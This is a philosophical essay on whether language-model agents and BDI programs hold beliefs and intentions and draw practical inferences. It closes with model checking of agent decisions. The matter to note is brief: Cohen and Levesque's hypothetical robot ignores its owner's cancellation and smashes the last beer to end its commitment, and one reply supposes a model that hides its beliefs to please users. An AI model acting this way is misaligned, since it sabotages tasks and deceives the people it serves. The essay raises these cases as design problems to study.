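Frankish asked ChatGPT, a language model that only continues text, a series of questions about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish argues that we could have predicted the gist of these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, it said Paris. He concludes that language models have millions of beliefs by the shallow standard. To find out whether they also meet the deep standard, we would have to look inside them.

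### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply both standards to language models. They begin with representation and take five conditions from different philosophical theories. To count as a representation, an internal state should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and exist because some process selected it for its usefulness.

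They argue that language models meet all five. For information and causation, they rely on experiments that read a model's internal activations and then edit them. One such experiment used a model that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. For structure, they cite a test in which GPT-3, which had processed only text, was given examples that matched names for shades of red with numerical colour values. It could then match names for shades of blue. For selection, training keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals to reproduce.

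Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the suspicion that a language model is just a lookup table. A small model learning a type of clock arithmetic first memorised its examples, scoring 100% on those and poorly on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method, did well on new sums and discarded what it had memorised. When researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the Othello model's training data, the model played those games just as well. These were small models trained on narrow tasks, so they show that training on sequences can produce more than memorisation, but not that any particular agent represents its user's plans. However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite some researchers who say the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few simple principles.

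Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. On his definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A system whose behaviour showed no stable direction could therefore represent a great deal about the world without believing anything. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether a system has dispositions to act from the question of whether it represents the world, and they reach no firm verdict on dispositions.

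One reason to doubt that a language model has beliefs and intentions is that it can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents strengthen this answer, because they divide a goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out its current plan.

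But the goals come from the user's prompt, and a typical session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods give models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They regard such instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a slight rewording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say the model was pursuing a goal.

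Two replies have been suggested. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the one playing chess has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps the model has one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The first reply is enough for a practical inference completed within one session, as registering for a conference usually is. However, it doesn't help if the agent gives up when the same request is reworded. The second is difficult to test, because almost any output could be an attempt to please someone.

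### Whether a language model can mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If they are right, an agent that writes "the conference requires registration" has not stated a premise, even if its next action fits the sentence.

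Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this sentence believing that the thing in the window is an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false. The sentence would be true if "bat" meant what her listeners take it to mean, so its meaning must depend on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, not a conscious thought. Sita has such an intention if an internal representation, here her concept of the animal, explains her choice of words.

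They give several reasons why a language model can't meet even this requirement. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the model assigns "bat" the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for language. Because developers train the model to predict tokens, it could intend only to predict the next one.

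The point about "bat" is weak. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the initial numbers for a word don't depend on context, but each later layer updates them using the words that came before. By the time the model produces an output, "bat" in a sentence about cricket can have a different representation from "bat" in a sentence about caves. This doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's further argument that any set of numbers is open to many interpretations, though someone could say the same about patterns of brain activity. As for training, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics.

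Other critics deny that meaning requires such specific intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine someone who has heard only one thing about Peano, a claim on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when she repeats the claim she says something false about Peano. She still refers to Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. They borrow Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some minimal intention of this sort might be necessary, but say they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

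Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better argument with a thought experiment. They imagine a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on text in that language would plausibly end up with the same internal settings and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the model's outputs depend on the statistics of the text and not on what the text means.

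### What kind of action an output is

Frankish grants that language models have beliefs and asks what desires they have. When people speak, they usually perform an act such as advising, warning or promising, and hope to affect the listener. Frankish sees no reason to attribute such aims to a chatbot. On Dennett's approach, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that advising anyone would meet.

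Frankish proposes that a chatbot has a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by requiring answers in verse. Frankish compares the chatbot to a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires. On this view, a chatbot that writes "I will register you tomorrow" is making a suitable move in the game, not making a promise or expressing an intention to register anyone.

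The chess comparison weakens Frankish's appeal to needs. A chess computer has no needs either, yet he is willing to say that it wants to play, because saying so helps us predict what it does. So needs can't be essential to having a desire on his account. A chatbot has only one desire because that one is enough to predict everything it does. Frankish gives the same reason for treating people differently. If we had only their words, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too, but their words are connected to much other behaviour that we couldn't predict that way.

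### When the model acts and corrects itself

An agent's words are also connected to its other behaviour. If the conference website returns an error, we can predict little about what the agent will do next from a desire to produce cooperative text. If we suppose that it wants its user registered, we can predict that it will try again or write to the organisers. By Frankish's own standard, that is a reason to attribute the desire to get the user registered. He could reply that the user's request is just another rule of the game, like the instruction to answer in verse. But if both descriptions predict the same tool calls, there is no real difference between them on a shallow theory. Frankish's remark that language models have no needs of their own still applies to agents, though it is more relevant to their autonomy than to whether they have intentions.

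The argument about meaning is also somewhat weaker for agents. Suppose a user asks an agent for a bat for Saturday's match. If the agent compares sizes in a sports shop and returns a toy animal that arrives by mistake, it is treating "bat" as the name of a piece of equipment. If an internal representation of such equipment explains these choices, the agent has what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. Their imaginary language is also less of a problem here. Swapping the meanings of words would leave a body of text unchanged, but it wouldn't change what happens when software submits a form, so a model that learned from the results of its actions would be learning from more than patterns of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the model receives those results as tokens, like everything else.

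Broome's account seems to require self-correction, but not every correction counts. A thermostat responds when the temperature is wrong, and a simple program can resubmit a form until it goes through, but both are correcting an outcome. Broome's reasoner can correct a step in her reasoning when she checks it and it no longer seems right relative to the rule she was following. An agent registering its user for a conference comes closer to this if it reads the confirmation, finds that it has signed the user up for a workshop run by the same organisers, cancels and looks for the conference form. Nothing had failed in the submission, and the agent changed course because what it had done didn't serve the end.

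Boghossian would require more than self-correction. He is interested in reasoning in which people are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others, and an agent might correct itself without such awareness. Asking the agent for its reason wouldn't settle the matter, because Boghossian holds that a reason must have helped cause the conclusion and so can't simply be whatever a person would offer if asked.

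The worry about instability also remains, and longer tasks create more opportunities for inconsistent behaviour. An agent may work around a failed form but give up on the same problem when the request is worded differently. A shallow theorist would then have trouble finding the pattern that justified attributing an intention, and a deep theorist would have to explain why the state that was supposed to guide the agent stopped guiding it. Even perfectly stable behaviour would not be enough to meet the deep standard, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same behaviour with a row for every error message and every correction.

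## Arguments over whether the system needs autonomy

When an agent registers its user for a conference, it is the user who decided to go. Some people conclude that the reasoning must be the user's and that the agent merely carries it out, as a car carries out its driver's decision to turn left. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by autonomy, because the word covers at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

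### Three senses of autonomy

In the weakest sense, a system is autonomous if it runs without step-by-step direction, as a washing machine does. In a stronger sense, it also chooses the means to its end, as an agent does when it is registering a user for an event, finds the form broken and emails the organisers instead. In the strongest sense, it sets its own final ends, which it pursues for their own sake. An agent that looks for the organisers' email address has given itself a new end, but not a final one, because it needs the address only to register the user.

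| | Runs without step-by-step direction | Chooses the means | Sets the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated machine | no | no | no |
| Fixed workflow | yes | no | no |
| Route planner | yes | only recommends them | no |
| Agent asked to register its user | yes | yes | no |
| Employee told to attend a conference | yes | yes | no |

The washing machine shows that running unsupervised isn't enough for practical inference. Choosing the means is closer to what's required, but a reasoner doesn't need several means to choose from. The original conference-goer had only one way to get in, and she still inferred that she should register. She had to work out for herself that registering would serve her end. A more detailed instruction leaves less of this reasoning to whoever follows it. An agent told only to "submit this form" might infer that clicking a certain button will submit it, but it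 won't have inferred that registering is a way to attend.

To see whether inference also requires setting the end, suppose a manager tells an employee who would rather stay at her desk to represent the company at a conference. The employee reads that the organisers admit only registered attendees, so she registers. The manager set the end, but the employee worked out what to do. The manager may not even know about the registration rule.

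The employee's inference doesn't seem to depend on her having a final end of her own for following the order, such as keeping her job. Most employees probably do have one, and someone could object that the agent doesn't. But Broome's rule doesn't include her reason for intending to attend, and the step to registering would be just as good if she were acting out of fear, loyalty or habit. People don't choose all their final ends either, since nobody decides to want food or company. Even van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), who set a high bar for agency in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, and they count nature as the designer of animals.

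The employee could also have refused, so her attendance is partly her own decision, which matters for praise and blame. But a conscript drilled until disobedience never crosses his mind can still work out that he needs a boat to cross a river. He does have to adopt the order as an end, which means looking for another boat if the first one leaks and stopping if his officer calls off the crossing. The premise check is whether a system has an end now, so a system can pass it wherever the end came from.

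### Machines that carry out someone else's conclusion

A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers with a joystick lacks autonomy even in the weakest sense. The operator wants to disable the bomb, sees the wire through the robot's camera and closes the gripper on it. The operator has the goal, knows the facts and reasons from both to the action. An AI agent would lack autonomy in the same way if a person typed every tool call and the software only ran it.

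Asking for a person's approval doesn't have the same effect. If an agent works out that it should submit the form and then waits for its user to click "approve", it has already done the reasoning. An employee who needs her manager's signature before she can register is in the same position.

A fixed workflow runs by itself but doesn't choose anything. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes a wind-up toy car with a set of notched plastic disks. A child fitted a disk into the car, and as the disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the wheels, so each disk produced a different route. If the car missed a table leg, it was because of luck or the child's good choice of disk.

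A workflow can contain a language model and still be like this car. Suppose a developer writes a script that fetches the conference page, has a model extract the fee, and submits the form. The model may infer something about the fee, but the script submits the form whatever the result, so the submission isn't the model's conclusion.

Berkich then imagines better cars. One has an echo-locator and a disk that cuts its own notches in response to obstacles. Another has a destination and adjusts its notches depending on whether it is getting closer. There may be no exact point at which a car starts to choose the means, but the car with a destination does so to some extent, unlike the original car.

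A route planner is harder to classify. It compares many ways of getting to Leeds and picks the fastest, which looks like choosing the means. But the driver is the one who wants to be in Leeds, and the planner only gives her a recommendation, which she can use as a premise in her own reasoning. If she ignores it, the planner calculates a new route. On the intention view, the planner hasn't reached a practical conclusion, because nothing in it settles what it will do. At most it has reached something like a belief about which route is quickest.

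If a navigation app's route calculation controlled a driverless car, its result would determine which way the car went, and the car would have to find its own way round a closed road. Similarly, a language model in a chat window could advise a user to register for something, and the same model could submit the form itself if a developer connected it to the right tools. Whether the model's output could count as a practical conclusion therefore depends partly on the software around it.

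### Baker's argument from the first person

In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no machine could be an agent, however it was connected to the world. She wrote that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires an irreducible first-person perspective that machines lack.

Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. On his view, to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. According to Baker, no name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus can sensibly demand that people find the killer of Laius, because he doesn't know that he is the killer. Small relies on the same point when he requires first-personal premises.

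Baker argued that machines lack this perspective because computers only transform input according to rules, and no amount of third-person information about oneself compels the step to first-person knowledge. If she was right, computers can't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes, since all of these require intentions.

Berkich argues that intentions don't require the perspective Baker describes, and he doesn't claim that a machine could have it. On Davidson's account, a person does A with the intention of doing B if she favours doing B, believes that she will do it by doing A, and these attitudes cause her to do A in the right way. She doesn't have to think "I shall". Baker could answer that the belief contains a hidden "I", since the person must believe that *she* will do B. Berkich replies that she needs only a belief that is in fact about herself, which requires some representation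 of herself but no self-consciousness. He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. Thog might be killed if he had to stop and think "I shall climb this tree" first.

Thog makes it plausible that people can act intentionally without thinking about themselves. But having a belief that is in fact about oneself doesn't seem to be enough. Oedipus's belief that the people of Thebes must find the killer is, in a sense, about Oedipus, because he is the killer, but it doesn't lead him to give himself up.

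Baker takes a middle position in her later book, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*. She describes the full first-person perspective as thinking of oneself as oneself, without using a name or description. In passages that Berkich quotes, she reserves this for persons but says infants and other animals have a rudimentary version. For example, a dog wants a bone, the bone is buried over there, so the dog digs there. The dog's reasoning is first-personal because the dog is automatically at the centre of the world it reasons about, and it needs no concept of itself.

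Like the dog, a language-model agent can act without first working out which agent it is. Its tool calls don't have to specify who will carry them out, because its own software runs whatever call the model generates. This changes when several agents share a log. If the log says that agent B will register the user, and B mistakes itself for agent A, it will wait for another agent to do the job. B needs some way to keep track of which tasks are its own, and a developer can test whether it has one. It's much less clear that B also needs to be conscious of being B.

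Berkich's second complaint is that Baker treats every computer like the toy car. He points out, correctly, that machines can gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error and even write programs, so what they know needn't have come from a programmer. But this does less damage to Baker's argument, because she held that third-person information isn't enough wherever it comes from. Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, and they made maps on the spot and compared routes by slope and obstacles. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and accepts that someone still has to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs and desires.

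### Whether anything is up to the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also discuss a Mars rover, but deny that it is an agent. In their view, it isn't up to the rover whether to explore or how to do it. The claim about "how" is hard to reconcile with rovers that picked their own routes, unless it means that engineers had chosen the method the rovers used to pick them.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, requires at minimum that some things be "up to" an agent. It's up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Van Lier's difficult case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and runs them on a robotic platform. The system does work that only researchers could do before, but people have often fixed its methods in advance, and it can try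 only what its equipment allows. Van Lier leaves open whether to call it autonomous or just automated at a higher level.

In their joint paper, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that an agent's actions must reflect what it has learned and done as an individual, and that it must be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone, for example, may start trying to crack open everything it finds. By this standard, they judge that the language-model agents of 2023 and 2024 weren't yet agents, because developers had prepared them for particular tasks and told them how to use their tools. They make a partial exception for a group of simulated characters in a virtual town, each run by a language model. Because the characters stored memories, made plans and acted on both, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call them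 genuine agents within the simulation.

These conditions describe an agent that learns and develops goals over time, but a single practical inference seems to require much less. Someone with severe amnesia, who remembers nothing before this morning, could read the conference page and register, and the employee can follow her manager's order without developing any new goals. An AI agent might therefore draw a practical inference without being an agent in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense. Their verdict on language models also depends on when they reached it, since an agent that keeps notes between jobs and changes its methods because of them would meet at least the condition about individual learning.

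List's conditions for free will are less demanding. A system must be an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from, and its intentional states must control what it does. None of these conditions concerns where the system's ends came from, so an agent working for a user could qualify.

List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even if its exact state at one moment fixes its state at the next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of circuits, there may be only one possible next step. But when we explain what the agent does, we mention only that it aims to register its user and has read the page. Those facts leave open whether it submits the form now, checks the fee first or asks the user a question. List says the same about people, whose brains may also be deterministic.

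On List's view, an intention controls an action if the person wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. This is close to the basing check. It also gives the right result for the bomb-disposal robot, because the operator's intention controls what the robot does.

List doesn't want to attribute free will to a simple chess computer. We can describe the computer as choosing the best move, but also as a device with a rule that takes it from each position to the next, and he thinks the second description explains it just as well. However, every deterministic program has such a description, and List notes that the rule may have to include the scoring of moves that it was supposed to replace. In practice, his test is whether a system is so complex that we can't feasibly explain it without mentioning choices. That makes free will a matter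 of degree, which List accepts, but it also means a sufficiently complicated chess program might have some free will.

Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom both List and van Lier discuss, concludes that we should think of their agency as part of a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. An employee is another useful comparison, because her reasoning is still her own even though her manager started the task and may supervise it.

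### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom focuses less on what happens inside a reasoner than on what reasoners owe one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains his view that asserting something means taking on a commitment, and understanding an assertion means keeping track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Suppose a colleague tells the conference-goer that registration closes on Friday. If she asks how he knows, he owes her a reason. She may repeat the claim to others and refer them to him if they doubt it. He can't then say that registration closed last week without withdrawing his first claim. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

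In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom explains action by comparing it with perception. In perception, something in the world leads to a move in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, as when a student sees a notice and says that the deadline is Friday. In action, a move in that practice leads to a change in the world. If the student says that she will register, other people may ask her why, as Anscombe would, and complain if she doesn't do it. On a strict version of this proposal, a system that nobody can hold to a commitment hasn't drawn a conclusion, however well its action suits its end.

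Users challenge AI agents and get reasons or corrections in return, so agents can seem to play the game of giving and asking for reasons already. Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system belongs among the participants if it can play the game, and that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent this.

Others think a system needs more than the right behaviour to take part in giving and evaluating reasons. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, language models produce candidate moves, and humans decide what standing these have. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour can't show that a system takes part, because current models lack the necessary commitments and entitlements. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue from Brandom's own premises that asserting something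 is an action, and therefore that only a moral agent can give or evaluate reasons.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that language models take part in linguistic practice, but distinguishes responding to norms from being bound by them. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user corrects it. The model apologises and says Canberra for the rest of the conversation, so it responds to the norm that speakers should correct their errors. But it may say Sydney again in a new conversation, which Leighton takes to show that it never revised a commitment. To be bound by a norm, a speaker has to recognise its claims as its own, admit when they conflict with the evidence, understand its reasons as a defence of those claims, and bear the consequences if they are wrong.

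The Sydney example is weaker than it looks. Someone with amnesia would also repeat the mistake the next day, but we wouldn't say she had never meant her correction. And an agent with memory between sessions could keep the correction. Leighton anticipates this and says that retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as treating it as binding. But if an agent remembers telling its user that it would register them, works around obstacles to do so, and reports its failure without being asked, it's hard to say what further behaviour would show that it treated its statement as binding. Leighton would say that it still lacks awareness of itself as the one who made the commitment, which returns us to Baker's demand for a first-person perspective.

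Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, argues that Brandom tries to explain people's commitments by how they treat one another, and that this fails to separate norms from mere regularities in behaviour. If this is right, defenders of the theory can't easily use it to argue that AI systems aren't bound by norms. Either the right dispositions are enough to be bound by a norm, and a machine could have them, or it takes something more, which the theory hasn't explained for people either.

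There is little direct evidence about how well models take on and revise commitments. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took one short answer from the language model Claude Sonnet, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the model towards more moral language and told it to assume a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. A single answer is weak evidence about models in general, or about agents that have to deal with the consequences of their earlier statements.

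In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that it is a mistake to look for agency inside an individual system. They see agency as a status that people give to one another and sometimes to machines, and as inseparable from holding someone accountable. They warn that companies may call their products agents to shift blame onto them. People could give an AI system this status or withhold it for reasons unrelated to how the system works. But the status people give an agent doesn't affect whether it would have submitted the form if it had read that admission was open to everyone.

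Some practical inferences also probably don't need a reasoner who can answer for them. Baker's dog can't defend its choice of where to dig, and a small child playing hide-and-seek may be unable to explain why she looked behind the hedge. A strict follower of Brandom can reply that neither of them really reasons. That reply would also exclude AI agents, but it requires rejecting inferences that most people would accept.

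## Proofs about programs with explicit beliefs and goals

The premise check looks easy for programs whose programmers keep beliefs, goals and intentions in separate labelled lists that anyone can open. These are called BDI programs (for belief, desire and intention), and engineers were writing them decades before anyone built an agent on a language model. Besides watching how such a program behaves, an engineer can prove that it will never make certain choices, whatever information it receives.

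### A theory of intention becomes a design

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday has settled the question, so she looks for a way to get the ingredients, ignores options that would keep her out of the kitchen, and doesn't reconsider unless something important comes up. (Researchers can look for these features in a language model's internal states.) Her plan is also incomplete, since she intends to buy cheese but not a specific amount. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains that intentions of this kind suit agents with limited resources because they reduce the options to a manageable number.

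In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for an artificial agent with limited resources, now known as IRMA. It stores beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of plans. One part of the program looks for ways to achieve what the agent already intends. A filter removes options that conflict with existing intentions, though an override can keep an option that looks promising enough. The program then compares only the remaining options. Other researchers built related designs, such as the Procedural Reasoning System, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) describes as one of the first concrete belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures.

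Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used formal logic to define how long an agent should keep an intention. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), an agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true, has chosen to make it true, and won't give up until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is doing it, so registering for an event by clicking the wrong button doesn't fulfil an intention to register. The commitment can also depend on a reason, such as the user's wish to attend, in which case it also ends if the agent believes that the reason no longer holds.

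Cohen and Levesque illustrate the difficulty with a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot agrees, then wanders off to do something else. After a repair, it brings the beer even though the owner has said not to bother. After another repair, it picks up the last bottle and smashes it, because its commitment ends once the task is impossible. So besides giving the agent a rule for keeping intentions, the designer has to stop it from getting out of a commitment by sabotaging the task.

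### One cycle of a BDI program

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster describe how programmers write such agents in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013). The programmer supplies some initial beliefs and a set of plans, each with a goal, conditions on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. A plan for the conference case might look like this:

```
Goal:      get the user into the conference
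Beliefs:   registration is required
           the user is not registered
Steps:     open the form
           submit the form
           add the belief that the user is registered
```

The program starts each cycle by updating its beliefs. If the conference page has loaded, it adds the belief that registration is required. It then selects a goal, perhaps conference registration, because the hotel booking can wait. Next it searches its library for a plan that serves the goal and whose conditions match its current beliefs. It adopts the plan above by adding it to its list of intentions. The program then carries out the next step, opening the form, and begins a new cycle. If the user has cancelled in the meantime, it can reconsider and drop the plan before submitting anything.

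The parts of a practical inference are easy to identify here, since the goal is the end and the beliefs are the factual premises. On the intention view, the agent draws its conclusion when it adopts the plan, and on the action view, when it submits the form. The step from premises to conclusion is built into the program that runs the plans, so the agent doesn't need a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, which avoids Carroll's regress.

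However, the program chooses between plans without representing why a plan would achieve its goal. The conference-goer worked out for herself that registering would get her in, whereas the program's author did this reasoning in advance and stored the result as a plan.

### Checking every run

Model checking explores every state that a program can reach, rather than running it on some examples as testing does, and checks whether a stated property holds throughout. When the program could receive either of two inputs, the checker follows one, then returns to the same point and follows the other. If it finds a run that breaks the property, it reports that run as a counterexample. If the number of possible states is finite, the search can cover runs of any length, because any run that continues long enough returns to a state the checker has already examined.

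Fisher, Dennis and Webster use Agent Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs the agent's actual code on a modified virtual machine. Some other model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, which may differ from the program itself. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that Agent Java PathFinder checks the agent before it goes into operation, so the checking doesn't slow it down.

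In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an example of a robot with two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The property to check is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four cases. Whether the property holds depends on which plan the programmer has given priority.

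| What the robot believes | Stopping has priority | Following has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | does neither | does neither |
| Obstacle only | stops | stops |
| Path only | follows the path | follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | stops | follows the path |

With the wrong priority, the robot still behaves correctly in three of the four cases, so a tester who never showed it an obstacle on a path would miss the mistake. According to Dennis, the errors that model checking finds are typically like this one, where the programmer hasn't properly specified what to do when several things happen at once.

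An engineer could also require that the robot never intends to continue while believing that the path is blocked. In the notation of Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, this is:

□ ¬(**B** blocked ∧ **I** continue)

The box means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". **B** blocked is true if "blocked" follows from the robot's stored beliefs. **I** continue is true if continuing is among the robot's goals and it has selected a plan for doing so. The formula therefore means that the robot never, in any run, has both the belief and the intention at the same moment.

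A BDI program updates its beliefs before it revises its intentions, so a robot that has just detected an obstacle will briefly believe the obstacle is there and still have the intention it should drop. Checking the property between these two steps would report a violation. The engineer could check only at the end of each cycle, or weaken the property so that the robot must drop the intention eventually. But the weaker property sets no deadline, so a robot that dropped its intention after hitting the obstacle would pass. Dennis and colleagues had a similar problem with convoys of self-driving vehicles. Their property language couldn't express how quickly a vehicle had to join, so they checked the timing separately with another tool and a simpler model of the agent.

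A robot that never moves would also satisfy the formula, so the engineer has to compare runs to show that the belief makes a difference. With the right priority, Dennis's robot follows the path if it believes only that there is a path, and stops if it also believes there is an obstacle. This is the same comparison as replaying the conference task with a page that offers open admission, except that the checker can make it for every combination of inputs. The basing check is therefore much easier for a BDI program than for a person or a language model, at least for those who think reasons are causes.

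### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues propose to verify the choices an agent makes given its beliefs. They prove that the agent never chooses something it believes will lead to a bad result. Engineers usually want to prove that nothing bad will ever happen, but Dennis, Fisher and colleagues think this is unrealistic for a robot in the real world, because nobody has a perfect model of the world. To cover whatever the world might do, they supply the agent's possible perceptions at random and have the checker explore every combination.

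One of their case studies is a satellite that has to stay on a particular path. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report that they couldn't prove that it would always believe it was on the path, since something might knock it off. They could prove that if it believes it has left the path, it will form an intention to return:

□ (**B** ¬on_path ⇒ ◊ **I** on_path)

Here ⇒ means "if ... then" and ◊ means "at some future moment". They also proved that the satellite would eventually believe it was on the path and continue to believe it, assuming that whenever it steered towards the path it would come to believe it had arrived, and that its procedures for staying there would maintain that belief. When they allowed for thruster faults that the satellite couldn't repair, they could still prove that it would either reach this state or report the problem to ground control.

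The researchers also found several bugs through failed proofs, when the checker couldn't verify that the satellite would always get back to its path. One bug involved a broken fuel line. Escaping gas can push the satellite off its path, so it has to switch valves and then work out a new route. If, during the repair, it received a request to move somewhere else, it could end up trying to go to two places at once.

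### True beliefs and successful actions

These proofs don't show that the agent's beliefs are true. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a robot that searches collapsed buildings, and prove that if it believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss someone under the rubble, it may leave that person behind without breaking this rule. If they also assume that the sensors and motors work correctly, they can prove that the robot will find the survivor or the area really is empty, but someone has to justify that assumption by other means.

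The proofs also don't show that an action will have its intended effect. The satellite can intend to return to its path even if its thruster doesn't fire. Similarly, a verified conference agent could submit the form to a server that loses it. On the intention view, the agent's practical inference would still be complete.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit by comparing the agent with a person. We consider people safe if they take account of the information they have and competently choose the safest option. The proofs also distinguish an agent that causes harm by accident from one that knowingly chooses a dangerous option. The comparison with people is fair but incomplete, because we also blame drivers who don't look. A robot whose obstacle sensor has been unplugged would never believe that the path was blocked, so it would never intend to continue while holding that belief.

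Assumptions about the world also make the checking faster, which gives engineers a reason to add them. Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four possible inputs, such as whether it is safe to accelerate and whether the driver is braking. Without restrictions on these inputs, the checker took 32 minutes and examined 4,906 states. These figures fell to just over 8 minutes and 1,677 states when the researchers assumed that the driver would accelerate only when it was safe and would never press both pedals at once.

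Real drivers might do either of these things, so the researchers added a monitor to detect violations of their assumptions while the agent is running. To test it, they removed the part of the program that could overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The altered program still passed the check under those assumptions but failed without them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly raised a warning. By then, the situation that the proof had excluded was already happening. Dennis suggests that the system might then hand control to a person or enter a safe mode.

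### Whether "belief" is only a label

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". Programmers would name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treat the name as evidence that the program understood something or had a goal. McDermott suggested calling the part "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still believe this. The same complaint applies to a list called "beliefs". The checker proves only that one symbol is never in one list at the same time as another symbol is in another list.

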